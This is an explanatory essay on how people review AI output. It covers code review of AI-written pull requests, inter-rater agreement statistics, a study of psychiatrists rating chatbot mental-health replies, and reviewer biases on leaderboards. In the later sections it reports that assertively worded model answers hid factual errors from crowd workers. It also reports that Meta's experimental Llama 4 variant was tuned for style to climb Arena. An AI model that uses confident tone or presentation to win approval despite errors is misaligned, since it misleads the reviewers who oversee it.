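Reviewers can start reading less carefully without anyone deciding that they should, and the change is hard to see because a hurried approval looks the same as a careful one. Faros AI, a company that sells software analytics, compared periods of low and high AI use at its customers' companies, using data on 22,000 developers. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* reports that the median time in review was 441.5% higher in the high-use periods, and 31.3% more pull requests went through with no review. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani finds the increase in unreviewed pull requests the hardest figure to dismiss, because nobody had decided to stop reviewing.

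A more deliberate approach is to check a sample. Suppose a team produces 300 changes a month, 15 of which contain a serious bug, and has time to read 60 of them properly. If it chooses at random, it will on average read three of the 15 and release the other 12, even if its reviewers never miss a bug. It will at least learn roughly how common serious bugs are. If it picks the changes that look riskiest, it will probably catch more, but it can no longer assume that bugs are as common in the changes it didn't read.

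*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 25% had used AI to decide which changes within a pull request deserved attention, and 13% had used it to decide between pull requests. This may be a sensible way to use limited review time, but if the AI wrongly classifies a dangerous change as routine, that change may go unread.

In practice, teams tend to review AI-written code less often than other code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI involvement. The rate was typically lower for AI-written ones, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very productive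 people account for most of it.

AI reviewers can keep up with the volume of AI-written code. Selvanayagam (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found about 45,000 pull requests that one AI product had written and a different one had reviewed, with a median wait of 1.2 minutes for the first AI review. These were only about 1.6% of the agent-written pull requests in the data. AI review of some kind is much more common. Among the companies that Chen and Stratton studied, 80% used it by March 2026, but AI agents wrote only 23.3% of the review comments, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*. A fast AI reviewer isn't necessarily accurate, and somebody still has to find out which mistakes it misses.

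Another option is to limit submissions. Some open-source projects now cap the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that outsiders may have open, or have switched pull requests off entirely. *the final bottleneck* describes Pi, a project that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers do not already trust. This keeps the queue short, but it also turns away newcomers with excellent fixes.

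Finally, Chen and Stratton argue that the bottleneck could shrink if AI-written code improves and needs less checking, though Infobae notes that their data do not yet show this. Even then, reviewers would need a way to tell that the code had improved before they could safely read less of it.

### Do stable revert rates show that no harm was done?

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused trouble. If hurried reviewers were letting through much more bad code, developers would probably revert more of it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. The share that developers merged stayed fairly steady, slipping from 91% to 85%.

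The researchers also checked how often authors fixed their own work. In the week after merging an AI-written pull request, an author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after merging other work, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. Authors who used AI were busier in general and did not seem to spend a larger share of their time fixing bugs.

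This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The human reviews that disappeared may not have been catching many bugs, or the AI reviewers may have caught the same ones. Either way, the company saved its reviewers' time with little loss of quality.

But a revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. Suppose a new payment page lets customers see one another's addresses. If nobody notices for three months, other code may depend on the page by then, so an engineer will probably repair it instead of reverting it. Code that works but is needlessly hard to understand may never be reverted, even if it wastes an hour of somebody's time every week.

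A stable revert rate can also hide a growing number of problems. If 2% of changes are reverts, 1,000 changes include 20 reverts and 3,100 include 62, and customers may have noticed all 62. He and colleagues estimate that AI use at the company raised the number of reverts per developer about 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The merge rate is an even weaker measure of quality, because it stays high when a reviewer approves everything unread.

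Other measures look worse. Osmani cites Faros AI's finding that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% as companies used more AI. That figure comes from a vendor, and other things may have changed between the periods it compared. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) reports that projects which merged agents' code without review had the largest maintenance burden from that code. Those projects may also have been less careful in other ways, which could explain part of the burden.

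A company could test this more directly by paying someone to thoroughly check a random sample of the changes its reviewers approved without comment. The count would then include serious bugs that no customer had complained about.

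## Why reviewers disagree

Reviewers with plenty of time still disagree. GDPval's experts agreed only about 71% of the time. Closer attention or clearer instructions can remove some disagreement. The rest persists however many reviewers are hired, because they want different things from an answer.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of outputs on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It flatters reviewers, because they also agree by luck. A coefficient called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

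κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what the two would reach if each kept their usual mix of verdicts but handed them out at random. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than luck gives 0. If two reviewers each prefer the first output half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so 71% agreement gives a kappa of (0.71 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.42. (GDPval's experts could also declare a tie, so their actual kappa would differ somewhat.)

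Chance accounts for even more of the agreement between reviewers when one verdict is much more common than the other. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of a label that applies to 95% of items. Two reviewers who each use it that often will agree 90.5% of the time by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). If they agree on 90% of items, their kappa is slightly below zero, and even 95% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.47.

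Kappa in its basic form compares two reviewers and treats all disagreements alike, so one star against five counts the same as four against five. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of reviewers, copes with missing verdicts and can give large disagreements more weight:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is the average gap between verdicts on the same output, and expected disagreement is the average gap between verdicts picked at random from the whole study. Researchers often look for an alpha of at least 0.8 and distrust data with an alpha below about 0.67.

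For ratings on a scale, many studies use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between outputs:

ICC = variance between outputs ÷ (variance between outputs + variance between reviewers + leftover variance)

The variance between reviewers reflects how lenient or strict each one is overall. The remaining variance covers everything else, such as a reviewer's mistake on a single output.

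Some versions of the ICC leave out the leniency term. Suppose one teacher gives three AI-written essays 3, 4 and 5, and another gives them 2, 3 and 4. ICC(3,1), which ignores leniency, is a perfect 1, because the second teacher scores every essay exactly one point lower. ICC(2,1), which counts leniency, is 0.67. Leniency hardly matters if the aim is to find the best essay, but if the pass mark is 3, the first essay passes with one teacher and fails with the other.

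Many studies report none of these figures. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a survey of 135 papers on machine-written text, only 18% of which analysed agreement.

### The same reviewer on another day

A disagreement between two reviewers is hard to interpret without knowing how often each disagrees with their own earlier verdicts. The usual test is to give reviewers the same items again once they have had time to forget them. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) calls a reviewer's consistency across such repeated judgments "stability".

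Researchers rarely test whether people give the same answers when they repeat a language task. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported such a test. They then had sixteen crowd workers label 50 texts for each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a tweet was offensive or whether one sentence followed from another, and label them again two weeks later. The workers agreed with each other 66.7% of the time and with their own earlier answers only 74.2% of the time. Individual workers repeated between 67.5% and 81.5% of their answers.

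If the workers had all held the same views and only wavered on hard cases, they would have disagreed with each other about as often as with themselves, which was 25.8% of the time. They actually disagreed with each other 33.3% of the time, so wavering could account for roughly three-quarters of the disagreement between workers, and lasting differences of opinion for the rest. Wavering's share may be larger if workers remembered some of their earlier answers. However, Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately chose texts on which earlier reviewers had disagreed, so typical texts would probably produce less wavering.

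Other reviewers are much more consistent with themselves. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order. No repeat rating differed from the original by more than a point. But different people agreed poorly about similarity of meaning, with an alpha of 0.33. A one-point change is meaningful on a five-point scale, but these reviewers seem to have had stable opinions that differed from each other's.

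Repetitive material makes consistency easier still. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes its author's months of correcting a computer's grammatical analysis of medieval Latin documents, which repeat the same legal phrases. The author made the same decision about a repeated phrase at least 99% of the time, and calls that an upper bound for the documents as a whole, since repeated phrases are the easiest to treat consistently.

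Reviewers' scores can also become more alike. When two people rescored 250 texts for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), their second scores correlated with each other at 0.68, more closely than either person's second scores correlated with their own first scores. Their scores moved most on the texts where they first disagreed most. Some of that movement would have happened anyway, because extreme gaps tend to shrink on a second attempt.

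Some model judges are very consistent but still disagree with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had a small model, LLaMA-3-8B, score 300 answers three times each. It gave the same score every time for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average human score. Other model judges are less consistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested model judges on a set of chatbot conversations, and even the most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

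### Carelessness, ambiguity and different standards

Suppose five people review an AI-written recipe to decide whether it is suitable for beginners. One approves it without reading it. Two read it carefully, but one takes "beginners" to mean adults who are new to cooking and the other takes it to mean children. The last two have adults in mind, but one believes that no beginner should deep-fry anything and the other thinks that a clear safety warning is enough.

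The first reviewer is careless. The next two answer different questions because the task is ambiguous. The last two understand the question the same way but apply different standards, and each could defend their choice. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that researchers should keep such variation in their data rather than remove it by majority vote, since more than one answer may be reasonable.

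The three causes should leave different traces:

| Cause | When the reviewer repeats the task | Other signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Verdict often changes | Reviewer fails hidden test questions | Better screening or a lighter workload |
| Ambiguous task | Verdict may change | Reviewers describe the task differently | Clearer instructions |
| Different standards | Verdict usually stays the same | One reviewer is steadily stricter, and their reasons conflict | Somebody has to choose a standard |

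Consistent differences between reviewers are easy to spot by comparing how often each one uses a label. For *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), reviewers marked texts that stigmatised mental illness. A newcomer who joined in the third round found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, while the two existing reviewers found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer could therefore agree with them on at most 63.3% and 58.0% of the texts, respectively. Random mistakes are unlikely to produce such a gap, but the rates alone are not enough to tell whether the newcomer had misread the instructions or had a lower threshold for stigma.

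Asking reviewers about their answers helps explain why they disagree. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), people judged whether one sentence followed from another and could choose several labels if they were unsure. They chose just one in 83% of their responses, so most of the variation was between people who each had a clear opinion. But people who are sure of their answers can still be inconsistent. In Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, workers doing the same kind of task changed 27% of their answers within two weeks.

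The explanations can also reveal disagreement between reviewers who gave the same verdict. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) reports that in about 13% of the data, people gave the same label but understood the text differently. Similarly, two reviewers might both reject the recipe, one because of the hot oil and the other because it leaves out the salt.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to identify the causes of disagreement from agreement figures alone. In their scheme, low agreement between reviewers who are consistent in their own judgments suggests different standards, while low agreement between inconsistent reviewers suggests ambiguity or poor work. To test the scheme, they had two language researchers label each text as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The labels were not significantly related to the agreement figures. However, the two researchers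 agreed only weakly on the labels, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47, so the scheme may have failed or the test may have been too noisy to show that it worked. Agreement figures are useful for finding contested items, but someone then has to examine why reviewers disagree about them.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) combined agreement figures with interviews. They wrote prompts in which imaginary people described mental health problems, varying the severity of the symptoms and how openly the person described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts, for a total of 360 replies.

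Three certified psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the rating scales, practising on other examples and discussing their differences. Each then rated all 360 replies alone, without knowing which model had written them. They used five-point scales for eight factors: the severity of potential harm, its likelihood, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical encouragement and boundaries (how clearly a reply acknowledges the limits of an AI system). This produced 8,640 ratings.

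Agreement was poor on every factor. The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and researchers commonly treat anything below 0.40 as poor. With all factors pooled, the ICC was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation in ratings came from differences in what the psychiatrists were rating.

Jafari and colleagues also measured how far ratings typically lay from the three psychiatrists' average, and report the greatest disagreement on suicide and self-harm. The distance was 0.598 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for those that might support self-harm and 0.461 for replies about ADHD. However, replies that might reinforce hallucinations had a slightly larger distance than those about suicide, at 0.602. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at 0.137 points.

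Psychiatrist A tended to rate replies higher than psychiatrist C did, giving a higher rating in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in only 15%. The gap was widest on boundaries, where A's average was 3.8 and C's was 2.1. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

In interviews afterwards, reviewer C said that a reply earned a high mark for boundaries only if it included an explicit reminder that it came from an AI and not a professional. C worried that the system could not determine how isolated users were, what help they could reach or what culture they came from. A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not be presented as therapy. More generally, A looked first for anything that could hurt someone. B cared most about whether a reply would encourage a person to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer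 a failure because the person might close the chat and never try again.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held different but equally legitimate clinical philosophies. B said that there is no objective test for a good response.

On boundaries, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, so the psychiatrists disagreed more than chance would predict. Jafari and colleagues infer that replies one psychiatrist rated highly tended to get low ratings from the others, but a steady difference in strictness alone can produce a negative alpha. If A gave every reply a 4 and C gave every reply a 2, their ratings of the same reply would always differ by two points, while two ratings picked at random from all their ratings would match about half the time. Alpha would be well below zero even though neither psychiatrist had ranked any reply above another.

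### How many reviewers would be enough?

When reviewers' errors are independent, averaging cancels some of them out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k reviewers from the reliability of one:

reliability of k reviewers = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the psychiatrists' pooled ICC, r is 0.269. Three of them give 0.807 ÷ 1.538, or about 0.52, which matches the 0.525 that Jafari and colleagues report for the average of all three. Solving the formula for k shows how many reviewers a given target requires:

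k = target × (1 − r) ÷ (r × (1 − target))

A reliability of 0.8 would take 0.8 × 0.731 ÷ (0.269 × 0.2) = 10.9, so eleven psychiatrists. The number varies a great deal between factors:

| Factor | One psychiatrist | Average of three | Psychiatrists needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 10 |
| Practical encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 11 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 12 |
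| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 16 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 16 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 18 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 21 |
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 |

Researchers use the same formula to plan studies. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by language models, cites an earlier collection in which two people's creativity ratings of the same drawings correlated at 0.39. Averaging eight ratings per drawing raises the reliability to 0.84. The benchmark's plan was to try out the ratings on 30 drawings and then buy as many per drawing as the formula required, which came to 12.

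Averaging also raised reliability in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, by Han, Shin and colleagues (2026). Trained reviewers judged how well AI models had interpreted remarks by teachers and their interviewers. Reliability was between 0.49 and 0.55 for one reviewer and between 0.74 and 0.78 for the average of three. These figures use the version of the ICC that excludes differences in leniency, so they are not directly comparable with the psychiatrists' lower ones.

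### Why averaging cannot settle a dispute over standards

The formula assumes that new reviewers resemble the existing ones. Suppose half of all psychiatrists share C's standard for boundaries and would give a certain reply a 2, while the other half share A's and would give it a 4. A panel of three might average 2.7 or 3.3, depending on its members. Two panels of 1,000 would both average very close to 3, so the average would be highly reliable, but no psychiatrist on either panel would think the reply deserved a 3.

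Voting has a similar problem. If 60% of psychiatrists held A's standard, a random panel of three would side with A about 65% of the time and a panel of eleven about 75% of the time. A large enough panel would almost always identify the more popular standard, but it still could not show whether a chatbot should remind a suicidal user that it is not a professional.

Sometimes people want to know the average opinion. A bakery choosing between AI-written cookie recipes may be happy to please the typical customer. Mental health replies are different, because too few warnings may lead some users to rely on a chatbot, and too many may drive away people who have nobody else to talk to. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging the ratings is therefore a policy choice about who bears the risk, even when the people who do it regard it as routine statistics.

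They suggest asking experts to state their approach before rating, and keeping each approach's ratings separate. The developers of a crisis hotline could then give more weight to the experts whose approach suits its callers. Choosing whose ratings to favour is harder for a general chatbot, whose next user may be mildly curious or in serious danger. They also recommend treating strong disagreement as a reason for more cautious behaviour or human oversight.

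Another option is to ask reviewers only whether a reply tells the user that it comes from an AI, which they should find fairly easy to agree on. Whoever runs the system can then decide whether every reply must do so, and take responsibility for that decision. This doesn't settle the dispute over standards, but it makes the dispute visible, which a rating out of five does not.

### How strong is the psychiatrists' evidence?

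Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, cannot represent their profession. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replications. Only one psychiatrist held each philosophy, so the study cannot fully separate philosophy from personal habit. C may be a strict marker who found good reasons when an interviewer asked for them. A partial check would be whether the 28 replies that C did not score 2 for boundaries were the ones with an explicit reminder.

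The prompts were synthetic and each reply stood alone, whereas a clinician would normally know something about the patient. B pointed out that reviewers had to picture the person receiving the reply, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." A fuller description of each patient might reduce this ambiguity. Some disagreements that look philosophical may therefore come from missing information.

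More training might also help. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe an earlier benchmark of AI-written summaries in which agreement between experts rose from a kappa of 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. Jafari and colleagues are sceptical of longer training, because experts who talk for long enough may converge out of conformity. Kappa can rise either because training helped or because the experts conformed, and the score does not distinguish the two. It would help to know whether the experts still applied the agreed standard when they worked alone months later.

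The ICC also depends on how much the replies differ in quality. Suppose differences between reviewers and random slips together contribute a variance of 0.5. If the quality of the replies has a variance of 2, the ICC is 0.8. If that variance is only 0.2, the same reviewers get an ICC of 0.29. All four models were capable, so their replies may not have differed much on some factors. This could explain part of the low agreement, but not the 1.7-point gap between A and C on boundaries.

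Jafari and colleagues also describe the harm ratings inconsistently, first saying that 5 is the best rating on every factor, but later that higher harm ratings mean more harm. C gave the highest ratings on both harm factors, so whether C considered the replies the least or the most harmful depends on which description is right. The claim that C's ratings fit a single strict outlook assumes the second is right. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from psychiatrists who would have rated the same reply differently on another day.

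### Tasks that are easier to agree on

Some reviewers agree almost perfectly. For the test of model judges described above, Tiwari had nine people score the same 300 answers from 0 to 100. The average correlation between pairs of reviewers was 0.967. The ICC for the average of all nine was 0.996, which the Spearman–Brown formula converts to about 0.965 for a single reviewer.

The answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. Many of the questions involved facts, arithmetic or explicit instructions, on which such a weak model makes obvious mistakes. It is easier for reviewers to agree that 7 × 8 is not 54 than to agree on the tone of a condolence letter. Even so, agreement this close is unusual on a 100-point scale, and other researchers should repeat the study before anyone relies on it.

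Agreement is also high when reviewers only have to report what happened. *CUA-SWE* (2026) tested AI agents that repair software by looking at its screens, and two reviewers reviewed the same 32 records of the agents' work. They agreed in every case on whether the agent had observed the relevant behaviour on screen, and in 31 of 32 on whether it had started editing before making a relevant observation (kappa 0.94). They agreed less on how well the agent had interpreted what it saw and diagnosed the fault. Many of those disagreements were about whether to record something as "not observed" or "unknown", and better definitions might prevent them.

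The same pattern appears in ratings of similarity between AI responses. Reviewers reached an alpha of 0.61 for similarity of form, which is visible on the page, but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. A developer can often raise agreement by asking about visible features, but the reviewers may then agree about something less important. For example, reviewers can count the sympathetic phrases in a reply more easily than they can judge whether it would comfort someone.

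### More items or more reviewers per item?

A developer who can afford 1,000 verdicts could have one reviewer judge each of 1,000 outputs, or ten reviewers judge each of 100. For estimating a model's average score, more outputs are better. If N is the number of outputs and K is the number of reviewers for each, and every verdict comes from a different person, then

variance of the average = (variance between outputs ÷ N) + (variance within an output ÷ (N × K))

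The budget fixes N × K, so the second term is the same for both plans, but the first is smaller with more outputs. If 27% of the variance lies between outputs, as in the psychiatrists' pooled ratings, the margin of error with 100 outputs is almost twice as wide as with 1,000. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise showed, using real ratings, that rankings of AI systems were more stable when one person rated each document than when two people rated half as many.

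One verdict per output cannot show whether people disagree about it. In the Google Research article *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) point out that two comments can both have a majority verdict of "toxic" even if one is a close call and the other is nearly unanimous. A developer who wants a model to reflect that difference needs many verdicts on each comment.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) built a simulator from real datasets of human verdicts, most of them on whether online comments or chatbot conversations were toxic, offensive or unsafe. One simulated model answered as the human population would, and another did the same with added noise. The researchers varied the number of items (N) and the number of verdicts per item (K) to find the smallest total number of verdicts with which a statistical test could detect that the noisy model was worse.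 They did this both for accuracy, which compares majority verdicts, and for total variation, which compares the full spread of verdicts.

| Collection | Accuracy: total verdicts | Reviewers per item | Full spread: total verdicts | Reviewers per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Unsafe chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive texts, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

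(These results are for a noise level of 30%. The number of reviewers is the one that gave the clearest result at that budget.)

Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five reviewers per item are often too few, that more than ten are often needed to capture the range of opinion, and that about 1,000 verdicts in total can be enough. The table supports this for the full spread of verdicts, but for accuracy, one or two reviewers per item were best in these three collections. Adding reviewers makes both models' majority verdicts more accurate, which hides the noisy model's faults, and it leaves fewer items on which to compare the models.

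Using the largest numbers of reviewers per item is also impractical. With 1,000 verdicts and 120 reviewers per item, a benchmark would contain only about eight comments. That can work in a simulation that draws every item from one simple distribution, but a real benchmark of eight comments would miss most kinds of unpleasant comment. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their recommendations by collecting new verdicts, because doing so would have exceeded their budget.

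The simulator also treats each verdict as if it came from a different reviewer, although real reviewers usually judge many items and bring the same leniency to all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues corrected this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) by resampling real verdicts while keeping track of who gave them. In the collection of toxic comments, the same people had judged every comment in a batch of 20. Accounting for this multiplied the number of verdicts needed by two to five, depending on the measure, and for accuracy the number rose from 500 to 2,500.

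Reviewing a short comment may cost a few cents, but developers who pay GDPval's estimated $86 per review can rarely afford ten experts for every output. They could instead give most outputs to one expert and a small random sample to several, which would at least show where the experts disagree.

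## How presentation sways reviewers

If a confident tone or neat layout impresses every expert reviewer, they can all approve a wrong answer. There is then no disagreement to prompt a second look.

### When a majority vote helps

If reviewers each judge answers as right or wrong with 70% accuracy and make their mistakes independently, the majority verdict of three reviewers is correct 78.4% of the time. All three are correct 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are correct 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). With eleven reviewers, the majority is correct 92% of the time.

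If the reviewers share a blind spot, so that the same 20% of answers fool all of them, each must judge 87.5% of the remaining answers correctly to be right 70% of the time overall. A bigger panel does better on those remaining answers but still gets the other 20% wrong, so adding reviewers can't raise its accuracy above 80%.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer is correct | 70% | 70% |
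| Majority of three is correct | 78% | 77% |
| Majority of eleven is correct | 92% | just under 80% |
| Two reviewers agree | 58% | 83% |

The reviewers with the blind spot agree with each other much more often than those on the other panel, although individual reviewers on both panels are wrong equally often. Choosing the panel with more agreement would mean choosing the worse one.

An influence can cause this problem without fooling every reviewer. If a confident tone makes each reviewer more likely than not to approve a wrong answer, a larger panel is even more likely to approve it. Similarly, a larger panel of psychiatrists more often sides with the more popular standard.

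### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that changed the tone. One instruction asked for cautious, uncertain answers, and another told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowd workers marked the errors they found, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers with factual errors were:

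| Tone | According to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, even though those answers contained the most. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The researchers checked 300 answers, about 60 for each of five versions of the instructions, so the differences between their own three figures could be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for that. However, the researchers knew what they were testing, and independent experts would have made a better comparison.

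Haste explains some of the missed errors. Workers earned 60p for checking a pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. The instructions were to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, which few people could do properly in that time. But the pay was the same for every tone, so haste alone does not explain why workers missed more errors in the assertive answers.

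A separate group rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. This doesn't show which caused which, since good answers may also sound more assertive. In an earlier round of the experiment, refusing a request lowered an answer's rating the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

Reviewers' general impressions also affected their judgement of the facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different question. The workers correctly called these answers irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though being irrelevant doesn't make an answer false.

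This experiment used models from 2023, so its error rates are out of date. The effect of tone may still hold, because readers who rarely catch a model making mistakes have less reason to check what it says.

### How leaderboards turn votes into ranks

Much of the evidence on other influences comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that opened in 2023 and has since changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Arena claims more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

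Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face tougher opponents. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which also ranks players in some sports and video games. It gives each model a score and predicts votes with the same kind of formula that Liu and colleagues use for a single reviewer's choice, on a different scale:

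P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's score − B's score) ÷ 400))

A computer then finds the scores that best fit all the votes. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote, and a 40-point lead means winning about 56% of the votes. If A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A scores higher than C even if A and C are never compared directly.

### Length and formatting

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the leaderboard, added style to this formula. The score gap between two models becomes the gap in their underlying strength plus a bonus for style:

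style bonus = 43 × length difference + 5 × difference in lists + 4 × difference in headings + 3 × difference in bold text

These figures are LMSYS's coefficients of 0.249, 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019, converted into leaderboard points. Each difference is divided by the two answers' total, so a 20-word gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than an equally good rival wins about 56% of the votes. An answer with one unit more of lists wins less than 51%.

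Formatting appears to matter more when length is left out of the formula. The bonus for lists, for instance, rises from 5 points to 19. Heavily formatted answers are probably also longer, so the formatting bonuses then include some of the effect of length.

Suppose model A beats model B in 58% of votes, a lead of about 56 points. If A's answers are typically one unit longer and otherwise similar in style, length accounts for 43 of those points. The adjustment removes them, leaving a lead of 13 points, which corresponds to winning 52% of the votes.

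Some real models moved a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Before the adjustment, Grok-2-mini was ten places above Claude 3 Opus. Afterwards, it was eight places below.

The adjustment may overcorrect. LMSYS acknowledges that it only observed votes and did not experimentally vary the length of the answers. An answer that explains its reasoning is longer and may also be better, in which case the formula lowers the model's score unfairly.

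Other studies also find that people favour longer answers, within limits. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tested models on spoken conversations, measured a length bias of 12.9% in human reviewers and 17.3% in model judges. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, ratings rose with length until the answers began to repeat themselves. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) compared GPT-4o's choices between long-form answers with people's. In 248 of the 419 cases where the two differed, people had chosen the shorter answer. Replacing human reviewers with a model judge could therefore worsen the bias towards length.

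Formatting may also sway reviewers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people, one of them the first author, each chose between the responses in 30 pairs. They preferred the response with markdown (headings, bold text and bullet points) 57% of the time, but with only 60 verdicts, that is consistent with no preference. Four of the five model judges chose the markdown version between 17 and 40 percentage points more often than the people did.

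### Friendliness

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone to the adjustment, using an AI model to classify each chatbot's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them and are disappointed by mild insults.

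Those win rates do not isolate the effect of tone, because cheerful answers may also be longer or come from better models. When the formula included the other features, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emoji was close to zero.

### The dispute over Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. In the announcement, which Willison quotes, Meta said that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena. That score put it in second place. Testers soon noticed that the Maverick they could download behaved differently.

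LMArena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version of Meta's Llama 4. In these, it consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this version was customised for human preference. The standard version later ranked 32nd.

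In Meta's defence, it had labelled the model experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Meta also denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions. But in January 2026, The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, had told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

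When LMArena adjusted for style, the experimental version fell only from second place to fifth. If length and formatting had been its only advantages, it would probably have fallen much closer to the standard version's rank. Either its answers were also better in substance, or voters liked something about them that the adjustment did not account for.

Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the site before the launch. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. If 27 identical models each had a margin of error of 20 points either way, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between.

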